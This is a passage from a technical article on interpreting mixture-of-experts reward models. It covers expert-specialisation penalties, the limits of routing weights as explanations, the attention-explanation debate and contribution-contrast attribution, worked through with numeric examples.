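To test whether the penalties work, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on data whose categories they knew but hid from the models. They used Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of Reddit questions with pairs of answers, and sorted 16 of its forums into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They left out two forums whose questions begin with telltale phrases. Each reward model had five experts and trained on 36,000 pairs.

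After training, the researchers labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation questions where its routing weight was highest. They then took the 50 test questions where each expert's routing weight was highest and calculated purity, the share that belonged to the expert's category. They calculated specialisation as the expert's accuracy on its category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on that category, in percentage points. The results are averages over three runs.

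| | Single head | No penalties | MiCRo | Sparse MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.7% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Routing entropy (1 = equal weights) | – | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Correlation between experts | – | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| Share of categories covered | – | 67% | 42% | 100% |
| Purity | – | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialisation | – | −0.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 |

Without penalties, the router gave every expert almost the same weight on every question, and the experts' score differences were strongly correlated. Wang and colleagues call such experts entangled. The purity of 60.8% overstates how specialized the experts were. Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so experts labelled "academic" would reach about 41% if their top questions were random. Those experts' weights were also only slightly higher on their top questions than on others.

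With the penalties, the five experts covered all four categories, and each was more accurate than the average expert on its own category. Two of them divided the academic questions by a distinction that the researchers' categories did not include. For example, a question about electron shells went mainly to one, and a question about Eastern and Western philosophy went mainly to the other.

The sparse model was 2.7 points less accurate than the version without penalties, which leaves it about level with a single head. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the router. In one run they examined closely, the expert that handled most fiction questions was also the most accurate on academic ones, at 69.5%, but the router gave it only 24% of the weight on those questions. An expert with 65.8% accuracy received 36%. Better routing might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy without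 changing the experts.

The paper also reports that the losses in that run were concentrated in the academic and professional categories, at 7.1 and 4.4 points relative to a single head. But weighting the category figures by the number of questions gives an overall loss of about 4 points, while the paper reports 0.9, so the size of the loss in each category is unclear.

The penalties reduced accuracy less on larger and more varied data. Wang and colleagues trained models with 20 experts on a sample of preference-700K, which combines several preference datasets. The penalties lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 83.8% and raised specialisation from 0.1 to 15.1 points. On LMArena, another preference dataset, they raised specialisation from 0.7 to 7.9 points. The mixture models there were 60% to 61% accurate with or without penalties, while a single head reached 64.6%, so most of the gap came from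 using a mixture rather than from the penalties.

### When the penalties are out of balance

Each penalty can do harm when used without the others. Wang and colleagues trained 27 versions of the model on the Reddit data, with three settings for each coefficient and one run per version. The table shows six of these versions. "Entropy per prompt" is the routing entropy from the previous table, and "overall entropy" is the entropy of the average weights.

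| Sparsity / balance / diversity | Entropy per prompt | Overall entropy | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | 74.4% | −1.0 |
| 0.5 / 0 / 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.027 | 44.0% | −0.9 |
| 0 / 0.5 / 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.126 | 49.2% | −0.1 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 43.2% | 0.1 |
| 1 / 0.5 / 2 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 92.0% | 1.4 |
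| 0.5 / 0.5 / 2 | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 85.6% | 5.8 |

The router sent every question to a single expert when the researchers used sparsity without balance, and it weighted all experts equally on every question when they used balance without sparsity. When they used both but left out diversity, the router sent different questions to different experts, but the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.78, so it made little difference which expert handled a question. Someone who looked only at the routing would wrongly think the experts had specialized.

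The version with a sparsity coefficient of 1 had the highest purity, 92%, even though its router had nearly collapsed. Purity is calculated from a separate ranking of the questions for each expert, so an expert with almost no weight on any question can still have high purity. Such an expert would get a clear label but have almost no effect on the scores.

Results also vary considerably between runs. In its single run, the version without penalties had a purity of 74.4% and an accuracy of 70.7%, compared with averages of 60.8% and 72.9% in the main test. That accuracy is only 1.1 points above the 69.6% of the version with the standard penalties. The gain in specialisation is better supported, since no version without both sparsity and balance exceeded 1.2 points.

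### What the experts allow an explanation to show

Suppose five experts have learned the same preference and the router weights them equally. If each scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, each contributes 0.2 points to the 1-point reward gap. This breakdown is accurate, but a developer can't learn from it why the response won, because an explanation based on experts can be no clearer than the experts that training produced.

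In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues found almost this situation when they trained 20 experts on Reddit data without penalties. On the pairs where an expert contributed most, it agreed with the full model about 99.8% of the time, because all the experts had learned nearly the same preference. Removing the expert changed the verdict on only 0.02% of those pairs, so the high agreement did not show that the expert drove the decision, as it normally would suggest. They got more distinct experts by applying the three penalties to the experts' contributions instead of to the routing weights.

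Penalties do not remove all duplication among experts. In the sparse model trained on preference-700K, two experts that both handled harmful requests had routing weights with a correlation of 0.96. The diversity penalty compares only score differences, so it doesn't stop two experts from receiving the same prompts. Specialisation also fell steadily when Wang and colleagues increased the number of experts from 10 to 50, perhaps because each expert had less data to learn from.

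The training data also limits what the experts can learn. If longer answers are almost always the more helpful ones in the preference pairs, no penalty can help the experts learn whether people wanted length or helpfulness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss patterns that are rare in the data or hard to separate, and that even well-trained experts may not match preferences that people would recognise.

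## What do routing weights explain, and what do they miss?

Routing weights are the easiest part of a mixture-of-experts reward model to inspect, since anyone with access to the model can compute them from the prompt alone. If the router gives one expert most of the weight on mathematics questions, it seems natural to call it the mathematics expert and use it to explain scores on those questions, though how good that explanation is depends on what one wants to know.

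### From weights to descriptions

To find out what an expert is for, Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, collect the 20 validation prompts on which it has the highest routing weight. They show these prompts to a language model, without any responses, and ask it to name one concrete feature the prompts share, such as a topic, a task or something the user wants.

The researchers then test the description on 200 new prompts, half from the tenth of the test set where the expert has the most weight and half from the rest. Another language model judges whether each prompt fits the description. Description fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the expert's routing weights. If it is high, someone who knows the description can predict which prompts the router will give to that expert. Description fidelity therefore measures a kind of faithfulness to the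 routing, not to the verdict.

The researchers also measured specialisation without known categories by comparing each expert with the average expert on the tenth of test examples where that expert had the most weight. The table shows the results for 20-expert models trained on preference-700K, averaged over the experts.

| Model | Description fidelity | Specialisation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 0.29 | 0.09 |
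| MiCRo | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Sparse MoE | 0.38 | 15.13 |

The penalties improved fidelity moderately, and specialisation much more, as described above. Without them, the descriptions still predicted the routing to some extent, but it hardly mattered which expert received a prompt. With a different backbone, fidelity was 0.41 for the sparse model and 0.23 without penalties. On LMArena, it was 0.23 for the sparse model and 0.08 without penalties.

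Even a correlation of 0.38 is modest. The yes-or-no judgement accounts for about 14% of the variation in an expert's weight, although a yes-or-no answer could never predict a continuous weight perfectly. Experts also vary widely around the average, as these five from the sparse model show.

| What the prompts ask for | Fidelity | Specialisation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The solution to a competitive mathematics problem | 0.42 | 32.0 |
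| A procedural task with numbers or lists | 0.51 | 26.0 |
| Technical advice on software engineering and IT | −0.19 | 19.5 |
| General information or advice on a broad topic | 0.62 | 8.6 |
| Help with illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The software expert tended to get less weight on prompts that fit its description, so the description is a misleading guide to its routing. Yet this expert was 19.5 points more accurate than average on its own prompts, so it had specialised in something that the description missed. The expert for harmful requests has one of the best descriptions and the lowest specialisation of all 20 experts. It may still judge such requests well, since the specialisation measure also falls when the other experts do well on them. Across all 20, the correlation between fidelity and specialisation is about −0.2, so a good description of an expert's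 prompts is no sign that the expert judges them unusually well.

Five annotators also rated the prompts and descriptions of five experts per model. They rated the sparse model's prompt groups significantly more coherent than the other models' groups. Its descriptions also got the highest ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem, so changing the weights and observing the effects provides stronger evidence.

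### Changing the weights

For this experiment, Wang and colleagues used Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), the dataset on which Shen and colleagues had tested MiCRo's heads. Each RPR example has two responses and two criteria, such as clarity and creativity, and each criterion favors a different response. Wang and colleagues trained models with ten experts and added the relevant criterion to each prompt. They did not assign experts to criteria in advance. After training, they found the 100 validation examples on which each expert had the most weight. They then matched each criterion to the expert whose examples most often involved it.

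They then removed the criterion from the test prompts, so that the model could not tell which response to prefer. Instead, they set the chosen expert's weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and scaled the other weights so that the total was 1. They compared each setting with the model when that expert's weight was 0. A desired flip is a pair that the model got wrong without the expert and right with it, and an undesired flip is the reverse.

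Suppose that, without the expert, the model scores the response that fits the criterion 0.6 points below the other, while the expert alone scores it 1 point above. At weight w the reward gap is

gap = w · 1 − (1 − w) · 0.6 = 1.6w − 0.6,

which is positive once w exceeds 0.375. The verdict would stay wrong at a weight of 0.25 and flip at 0.5.

In the sparse model, the share of wrong verdicts that flipped rose steadily with the chosen expert's weight, reaching more than 60% when that expert had all the weight. Averaged over the four weights, this share was 4.2 points higher than for the strongest alternative, and the rate of undesired flips stayed low. Models trained without the penalties responded much less to changes in the expert's weight.

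This is the best evidence that routing can reveal something about how experts judge, because the researchers chose the experts by their routing and correctly predicted which way the verdicts would shift. But part of the effect did not depend on which experts they chose. Giving more weight to a random expert in the sparse model also changed many verdicts, because the model's experts disagree with one another.

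The result also depends on an unusual feature of the training data. The prompts stated what made a response better, so the router could send "prefer the clearer answer" and "prefer the more creative answer" to different experts. The prompts routed to an expert therefore reveal its preferences. But an ordinary user asking about garlic doesn't say whether the answer should be long, confident or apologetic. With prompts like these, an expert may have a strong preference about length that the prompts routed to it would not show.

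### The same weights for both answers

The router's input is the prompt, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of the reward gap but leaves every routing weight unchanged. The weights alone therefore cannot explain why one response scored higher than the other.

A high weight doesn't guarantee that an expert affected the outcome. Suppose, again with invented scores for the garlic question, that the cooking expert (weight 0.877) scores A only 0.05 higher than B, while the academic expert (weight 0.123) scores B higher by 1. A's weighted lead is then 0.877 × 0.05 − 0.123 × 1, or about −0.08, so B wins. Someone who looked only at the weights would attribute B's win to the cooking expert, even though that expert scored A slightly higher.

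This problem is smaller when the weights are more concentrated. On one legal question, about neighbours who kept calling the police over noise, the professional expert had a weight of 0.989 and the fiction expert had 0.011. The fiction expert would need a score difference about 90 times as large to overturn the professional expert's preference. On a question about Eastern and Western philosophy, two academic experts had weights of 0.777 and 0.222, so the second would need a difference only 3.5 times as large to overturn the first's preference. Strongly concentrated weights can therefore show which expert determined the overall preference, provided that its scores for the two answers differ, but not which property of the answers it responded to.

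The descriptions have the same limit, because the language model that writes them never sees a response. *Beyond Routing Weights*, by Wang and colleagues, lists descriptions obtained from routing weights on Reddit data. One describes questions about the lore of a fictional franchise, and one describes requests for baking advice. Another, from a sparse model, mentions a specific question seeking "factual information, advice, or an opinion", which would fit most Reddit posts. None of them describes a response. If one legal expert scored long responses higher and another scored short ones higher, both could get the description "asks for legal advice", and a developer looking for length bias would not find it in the descriptions. In the same paper, the pairs on which an expert contributed most reflected the model's verdicts better than the pairs on which it had the most weight.

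### Weight and accuracy

In the Reddit run with the mismatch on academic questions described earlier, the expert with the most routing weight was also the best judge for only two of the four question categories.

| Category | Expert with the most weight | Its weight | Its accuracy | Most accurate expert | Its weight | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Academic | 36% | 65.8% | Fiction | 24% | 69.5% |
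| Professional | Professional | 55% | 67.5% | Fiction | 25% | 68.8% |
| Cooking | Cooking | 68% | 68.4% | Cooking | 68% | 68.4% |
| Fiction | Fiction | 51% | 68.3% | Fiction | 51% | 68.3% |

The fiction expert was the most accurate in three categories. It is labeled for the category where the router used it most, but it did slightly better on academic and professional questions than on fiction.

The differences are small, though. The fiction expert was right on about 5 more of the 384 professional test questions than the professional expert, which could easily be chance. On academic questions, it was right on about 23 more out of 617. The table also comes from a single run. It averages the weights over each category, so the router may have chosen well on individual questions.

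An inaccurate expert with a large weight can still decide a verdict, and a faithful explanation should name it. But the mismatch means we can't assume an expert is good at judging a kind of question just because the router uses it there. Checking that requires measuring the expert's accuracy, as Wang and colleagues did.

### An earlier dispute about attention weights

Researchers had already argued over a similar shortcut in language models. An attention mechanism gives each word in a text a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the words' internal vectors. Papers often showed these weights as a heatmap over the text and presented the brightest words as the reason for the model's output.

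Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, in tasks such as classifying film reviews. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. They found that neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a measure based on gradients (how much the output responds to small changes in each word) was about 0.37.

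They also shuffled the attention weights and searched for very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. For one negative review, the trained model attended strongly to "waste". They found alternative weights that attended to "was" instead and gave the same output, a 1% probability that the review was positive. In some cases, such as hospital records with clear evidence of diabetes, changing the attention did change the prediction.

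This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information between words before it applies attention, so the vector at the position of "was" may already carry information from "waste". In a simpler model that encoded each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Experts can be interchangeable in the same way. If every expert scores A 1 point higher than B, the reward gap is 1 whatever the routing weights are. A reward model trained without penalties comes close to this, so its routing weights would fail Jain and Wallace's test. The sparse model's routing weights do better, since changing them in the steering experiment changed many verdicts.

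Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model may have several valid explanations, so finding another set of weights does not make the original explanation false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly, separately for each text, instead of training a model to produce the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether a model needed attention at all. On two news tasks, making all the attention weights equal hardly reduced performance, so they set those tasks aside as uninformative. They also retrained models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. Then they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, although the attention weights could not be changed as much as Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

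To test whether the imitating model's weights were as meaningful as the original ones, they imposed each set on a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the network's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating model's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On one of the four datasets, about anaemia, the imitating model's weights worked just as well.

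Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the evidence that attention correlates poorly with other measures. They also agreed that anyone who wants the one faithful account of a model's decision should be cautious, because models with different attention can make the same predictions. Their defence better supports treating attention as a plausible explanation, or as a partial view of the model, than as the cause of an output.

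### Multiplying the weight by what it weights

A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that the weight is only one of two factors in the calculation. An attention mechanism outputs

output = Σⱼ weightⱼ · vectorⱼ,

where vectorⱼ is the transformed vector of word j. A large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing. They therefore measured the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

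The difference was large in BERT, a widely used language model of the time. An earlier study had found that BERT gives very high attention to the separator, a marker between passages that has no meaning of its own, but that changing this attention barely affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the separator's vectors tended to be small where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also reduced the influence of very common words through the size of their vectors, which the weights alone did not show. In a translation system, the weighted vectors matched words across languages more accurately than the weights did.

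A mixture-of-experts reward model has the same structure, with a routing weight in place of the attention weight and an expert's score difference in place of the vector. The cooking expert in the garlic example is like BERT's separator because it has a large weight but a score difference close to zero. The calculation is simpler for the reward model because each score difference is a single signed number, and the weighted differences add up exactly to the reward gap. The lengths of the vectors in attention do not add up to the length of the output, since vectors can point in different directions and partly cancel.

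### Where the attention dispute stands

Researchers still disagree about whether attention counts as an explanation, partly because they want different things from explanations. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to learn which input words mattered, when saliency methods exist for that purpose. Saliency methods estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, did not expect the disagreement to be resolved soon.

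Recent work tends to combine attention with another method. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) explores using attention within established explanation methods. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws are relevant to a court case. It treats attention as a partial explanation and checks it by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

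Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, still call the matter contested. They pushed the attention of four small language models towards articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but performance did not change in two models, seemed to get worse in one, and showed mixed results that roughly cancelled out in the last. They conclude that these tokens contribute through what their internal vectors contain rather than the attention they receive. The evidence is limited because they ran the two Llama models with only two random seeds each and confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances, while the missing effects were at longer ones.

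However researchers define an explanation, a routing weight in a reward model shows how much the model uses an expert's output. To know what the expert added, one also has to look at the output.

### Where routing weights are enough

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that routing reveals the kinds of prompt in which experts specialise, but not how the experts evaluate individual responses. They argue that this information is still useful for personalisation, because users value different things in different contexts and a developer can adjust how much each expert counts.

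Their results are evidence that separate experts are useful. They froze the experts in models trained on preference-700K and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of a new preference from RPR. Averaged over seven preferences, the sparse model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 72.1%, while the same architecture without penalties went from 43.9% to 53.5%. With models trained on LMArena, the sparse model gained more but started lower, and the two ended almost level, at 79.2% and 78.7%.

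These gains do not show that the descriptions are right, because the procedure adjusts the weights to fit the examples and never uses the descriptions. Wang and colleagues looked at which expert gained the most weight, and some matches made sense, such as factual accuracy with the expert for summarising or extracting information from a text. For innovativeness, however, it was the expert for questions with a factual error, a logical fallacy or an absurd premise, and nothing in the description of its prompts explains why it would favour innovative answers.

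Routing weights therefore faithfully show where the model uses an expert. They are exact for any given prompt because they are part of the calculation, but a description of the pattern across prompts may be wrong and needs testing, as with the software expert. They can also rule experts out, because an expert with a weight of 0 had no direct part in a verdict, however strong its preference. They do not reliably show why one response beat another or what an expert rewards. A developer who suspects that the legal expert favours long answers has to look at how that expert scores them.

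## How does contribution attribution work?

An expert affects a verdict only if the router gives it some weight and it scores the two responses differently. Contribution attribution multiplies the routing weight by the score difference. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues call this product the contribution contrast. Their interpretation method, Contribution-Contrast (CoCo), describes each expert using the preference pairs with its largest contribution contrasts.

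Much of what a contribution means follows from the formulas for the score and the training loss. Everything before the description of CoCo is derived from those formulas and illustrated with invented numbers, not found by experiment.

### Splitting the reward gap

For a prompt x with a chosen and a rejected response, the reward gap is the difference between two weighted sums:

gap = Σₖ weightₖ(x) · scoreₖ(x, chosen) − Σₖ weightₖ(x) · scoreₖ(x, rejected).

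The router reads only the prompt, so each expert has the same weight in both sums. Collecting the two terms that belong to each expert gives

gap = Σₖ weightₖ(x) · [scoreₖ(x, chosen) − scoreₖ(x, rejected)] = Σₖ weightₖ(x) · differenceₖ.

Each term in the last sum is one expert's contribution contrast, or contribution for short. The contributions add up to the gap exactly. If the router also took the responses as input, an expert could have a different weight for each response, and part of the gap would come from the change in weights rather than from any expert's preference.

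A positive contribution favours the chosen response and a negative one favours the rejected response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that a person prefers the chosen response are e^gap. Since the gap is the sum of the contributions, each expert multiplies those odds by e^contribution.

The following example has four experts.

| Expert | Routing weight | Score difference | Contribution |
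|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −3.0 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.35 |

The gap of 0.35 corresponds to a 59% probability that a person prefers the chosen response. Expert 2 contributed the most, multiplying the odds by about 1.5. Neither the routing weights nor the score differences alone would identify it as the largest contributor. Expert 1 had the highest routing weight but barely distinguished the two responses, so it multiplied the odds by only 1.07. Expert 4 had the largest score difference, but the router gave it only 2% of the weight.

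The experts that favoured the chosen response contributed 0.59 in total, and expert 3 cancelled 0.24 of it, leaving a gap of 0.35. Contributions of 5.00 and −4.65 would leave the same gap, so a small gap can mean either that all the contributions were small or that large ones cancelled out. The individual contributions distinguish these cases, but the whole model's score doesn't.

### Removing an expert

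Researchers can check an attribution by removing an expert and seeing whether the verdict changes. They can leave the other weights alone or rescale them to sum to 1 again. Wang and colleagues rescaled them in the steering experiment described earlier. The table shows the reward gap in the example after each removal.

| Expert removed | Gap, other weights unchanged | Gap, other weights rescaled |
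|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Only removing expert 2 flips the verdict. Removing an expert does this exactly when its contribution has the same sign as the gap and is larger in absolute value.

To see why, suppose the gap is positive. Removing expert k while leaving the other weights unchanged makes the gap equal to gap − contributionₖ, which is negative only if the contribution is larger than the gap. If the two are equal, the result is a tie. The same argument works for a negative gap with the signs reversed. Rescaling then divides the new gap by 1 − weightₖ, which is positive as long as some other expert has weight, so rescaling doesn't change the gap's sign.

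The size can change a lot, though. Expert 1 contributed +0.07, yet removing it and rescaling raises the gap from 0.35 to 0.93. Its score difference of 0.1 was smaller than the overall gap, so its large weight was diluting the stronger preferences of the others. In general, removal with rescaling lowers the gap by

weightₖ · (differenceₖ − gap) / (1 − weightₖ),

which is negative for any expert whose score difference is below the gap. A researcher who measured importance by this change would conclude that expert 1 had worked against the chosen response, although it scored that response higher. The two kinds of removal always agree on whether the verdict flips, but they can disagree about which way an expert pushed.

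Removing one expert therefore cannot flip a verdict on which all the experts agree. If every contribution is positive, none can exceed their sum. This fits the near-identical experts described earlier, whose removal changed only 0.02% of verdicts. A low flip rate can mean that the experts agree, so it does not by itself show that an attribution is wrong.

Duplicate experts complicate the test. Suppose training had produced two copies of expert 2, each with a weight of 0.10. Each copy would contribute 0.20, less than the gap of 0.35, so flipping the verdict would require removing both, for a combined 0.40. Because contributions add, removing a group of experts flips the verdict exactly when their combined contribution has the same sign as the gap and is larger in size. A researcher who finds two experts with the same role should therefore add their contributions before judging how much that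 role mattered.

### Explaining the score of a single response

Preference training does not determine each expert's weight times its score for a single response, so the same method cannot reliably explain one response by reporting those products.

Suppose the four experts in the example give the chosen response scores of 1.0, 2.5, −1.0 and 4.0. Multiplied by the weights, these become 0.70, 0.50, −0.08 and 0.08, for a total of 1.20. Expert 1 seems to be the main reason for the score. But if we subtract 1 from every score that expert 1 gives, to any response, its contribution to this score falls from 0.70 to 0, and expert 2 becomes the main reason.

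Yet the loss and the verdict stay the same on every preference pair, because Expert 1 still scores the chosen response 0.1 higher than the rejected one. The first section explained that reward scores have no fixed zero point, and the same is true of each expert's scores. Each expert can therefore have its own arbitrary constant, which affects both the total score and how it divides among the experts. Preference training does constrain the scale of an expert's scores, because doubling its score differences would change the predicted probabilities.

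A reference response solves the problem. For the same prompt, the contribution of expert k to response y relative to the reference is

weightₖ(x) · [scoreₖ(x, y) − scoreₖ(x, reference)].

Any constant added to an expert's scores cancels when two responses are compared. In a preference pair, the rejected response is the reference for the chosen one. To explain a single response, a developer has to supply a reference, such as a refusal, a typical answer from the starting model, or the average over several answers.

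The choice of reference can change the explanation. Suppose a different answer to the same prompt got scores of 0.0, 2.4, −1.0 and 4.0. Compared with that answer, the chosen response gains 0.70 from expert 1 and 0.02 from expert 2, so expert 1 is now the main reason it scores higher. Both explanations are correct, because the chosen response beats the two alternatives for different reasons.

Other attribution methods involve the same choice when they replace missing inputs with a baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the baseline heavily influences the result and that a neutral one may not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that for data in tables, using zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the attribution. With a reward model, the baseline can at least be an actual answer that people can read,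 which makes the comparison easy to understand.

ArmoRM is different because its experts learn from absolute ratings. Adding 1 to every helpfulness prediction would move the predictions away from the annotators' ratings and increase the squared-error loss. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give an example on the model's documentation page, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*. Annotators rated a list of synonyms for "beautiful" 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, and the model predicted 2.78 and 1.30. The page's example code also checks that the 19 predictions, multiplied by their coefficients, add up to the final score within a small tolerance.

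The zero point is partly a convention. The code converts HelpSteer predictions back to ratings by multiplying by 5 and subtracting 0.5, so a prediction of 0 corresponds to a rating of −0.5, which no annotator would give. With a different zero, the same rating would contribute a different amount to a single response's score, but differences between two responses would stay the same.

The example code then lists the three objectives with the largest coefficients by magnitude. Like an explanation based on routing weights alone, this list ignores the predictions that the weights multiply. For the question about synonyms, code complexity is first, at 0.199. Verbosity is second, at −0.109. Its coefficient is negative because ArmoRM's length correction subtracts verbosity from the other objectives. Multiplied by the predicted verbosity rating, it contributes about −0.04 to the score. The page does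 not show the prediction for code complexity, so readers cannot tell how much that objective added to the score of the response, which is a list of adjectives.

### Comparison with Shapley values

Shapley values are a standard way to divide a result among the components that produced it. They come from cooperative game theory, where several players earn a joint payoff and want to share it fairly. Imagine the players joining one at a time, and record how much the payoff changes when each one joins. A player's Shapley value is its average change over all possible joining orders. In the notation of *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), this is

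φₖ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with k) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that lacks player k, s is the size of the group, n is the number of players, and v(S) is the group's payoff.

The formula is appealing because it follows from a few reasonable requirements. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) lists four: the values add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal values, a player that never changes the payoff gets zero, and a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Before using the formula, one must decide what v(S) is when some players are absent.

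With experts as players, v(S) is the reward gap when only the experts in S take part. Suppose first that an absent expert counts as zero and the other weights stay the same. Then v(S) is the sum of the contributions in S, and adding expert k changes it by contributionₖ, whichever experts are already in S. Expert k's Shapley value is the average of these changes, so it equals contributionₖ.

For a pair of responses, setting an absent expert's score difference to zero treats the expert as if it rated both responses equally. For a single response, the meaning of a zero score depends on the arbitrary constant described above, so calculating a Shapley value would also require a reference response.

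The results in the example are very different if the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 whenever an expert is absent and if the gap is 0 when no experts are present.

| Expert | Shapley value, absent experts count as zero | Shapley value, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −0.24 | −1.74 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.78 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each column adds up to the gap and satisfies the four requirements for its own definition of v. With rescaling, expert 4 becomes the most important and expert 1 appears to oppose the chosen response. In a quarter of all orders, expert 4 joins first, receives all the weight and produces a gap of 6.0. These orders account for 1.5 of its rescaled value of 1.78, although the router gave it a weight of only 0.02 on this prompt. The contributions divide the gap that the model produced, while the rescaled values average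 over many versions of the model that were never used to produce a score.

The comparison shows why an attribution isn't necessarily right just because it is a Shapley value. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* explains that different definitions of absence carry different assumptions and are not interchangeable. Contributions are also much simpler to calculate, because they require only one multiplication per expert once the scores and weights are known, while a model with 20 experts has more than a million possible groups.

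### When the training loss and the score disagree

Contributions explain a mixture model's score, but the expert-level loss does not optimise that score directly. The loss averages the experts' probabilities, while the final reward averages their scores, so the two can favour different responses.

Suppose two experts have weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and score differences of +5 and −1. Their contributions are +1.5 and −0.7, so the gap is +0.8 and the model ranks the chosen response higher, with a Bradley–Terry probability of 69%. The average that appears in the loss is

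0.3 · σ(5) + 0.7 · σ(−1) = 0.3 · 0.993 + 0.7 · 0.269 = 0.486,

which slightly favours the rejected response.

Shen and colleagues assume that annotators belong to hidden groups, one for each expert, and each weight is the probability that an annotator belongs to that expert's group. Out of 1,000 annotators, 300 would belong to the first group, and about 298 of them would pick the chosen response. About 188 of the 700 in the second group would also pick it, for a total of 486, so the chosen response would narrowly lose a vote. It wins when the model adds scores instead, because the first group's preference is strong enough to outweigh the second group's larger size.

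Increasing an already large score difference has little effect on the loss but a large effect on the contributions. If the first expert's difference rose from +5 to +10, the averaged probability would increase by only 0.002, but the expert's contribution would double to 3.0 and the gap would rise to 2.3. The preference data therefore barely constrains the exact size of such a difference, even though the difference could dominate both the final score and an explanation of it.

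Contributions are still faithful, because they explain the averaged score, which is what a policy trained on the model's scores receives and what shapes its behaviour. They may not explain how well the model predicts annotators' choices when those predictions use the averaged probability. In the four-expert example, the two calculations nearly agree, with the averaged probability giving 57% and the averaged score giving 59%.

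### From contributions to descriptions

A list of contributions tells a developer that expert 2 mattered most on a pair, but not what expert 2 responds to. CoCo produces a description of each expert in four steps:

1. Calculate the expert's contribution on every preference pair in the validation set, about 4,000 pairs in these experiments.
2. Ignore the signs, rank the pairs by the size of the contribution, and keep the top ten.
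3. Give a language model the prompt and both responses for each of these pairs, and mark the response that received the larger contribution from the expert.
4. Ask the language model for one concise description of the pattern that the pairs share.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting to write the descriptions. They let it describe a kind of prompt, a property of the favoured responses, or both. If the prompts shared a topic but the favoured responses had nothing in common, it was to describe only the topic. They also told it not to count repeated prompts as extra evidence or assume that a high contribution means high quality.

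The last instruction matters because the response an expert favours may be the one annotators rejected. In the example, expert 3 favoured the rejected response with a contribution of −0.24. If that were one of its ten largest contributions, CoCo would include the pair and mark the rejected response as the expert's favourite. The description is supposed to capture what the expert rewards, including preferences that people don't share.

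The ranking compares one expert's contributions across pairs, so even an expert that rarely contributes much has a top ten, and it may not have been the main contributor on any of those pairs. Expert 2 determined the verdict in the example, but its contribution of 0.40 might not be among its ten largest. To explain that verdict, a developer would first calculate the contributions on the pair, then read expert 2's description and check that it fits the two responses. The description is based on about 0.25% of the validation pairs, all extreme cases for that expert.

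### Penalties on contributions

CoCo can describe the experts of any model of this kind, but its descriptions will be more useful if the experts contribute in different ways. Wang and colleagues therefore trained models with 20 experts using the same expert-level loss and adapted versions of the sparse model's three penalties. They left the architecture unchanged.

They first convert the contributions on each pair to shares:

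shareₖ = |contributionₖ| / (Σⱼ |contributionⱼ| + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the four-expert example, the shares are 8.4%, 48.2%, 28.9% and 14.5%. **Local sparsity** is then the average over pairs of

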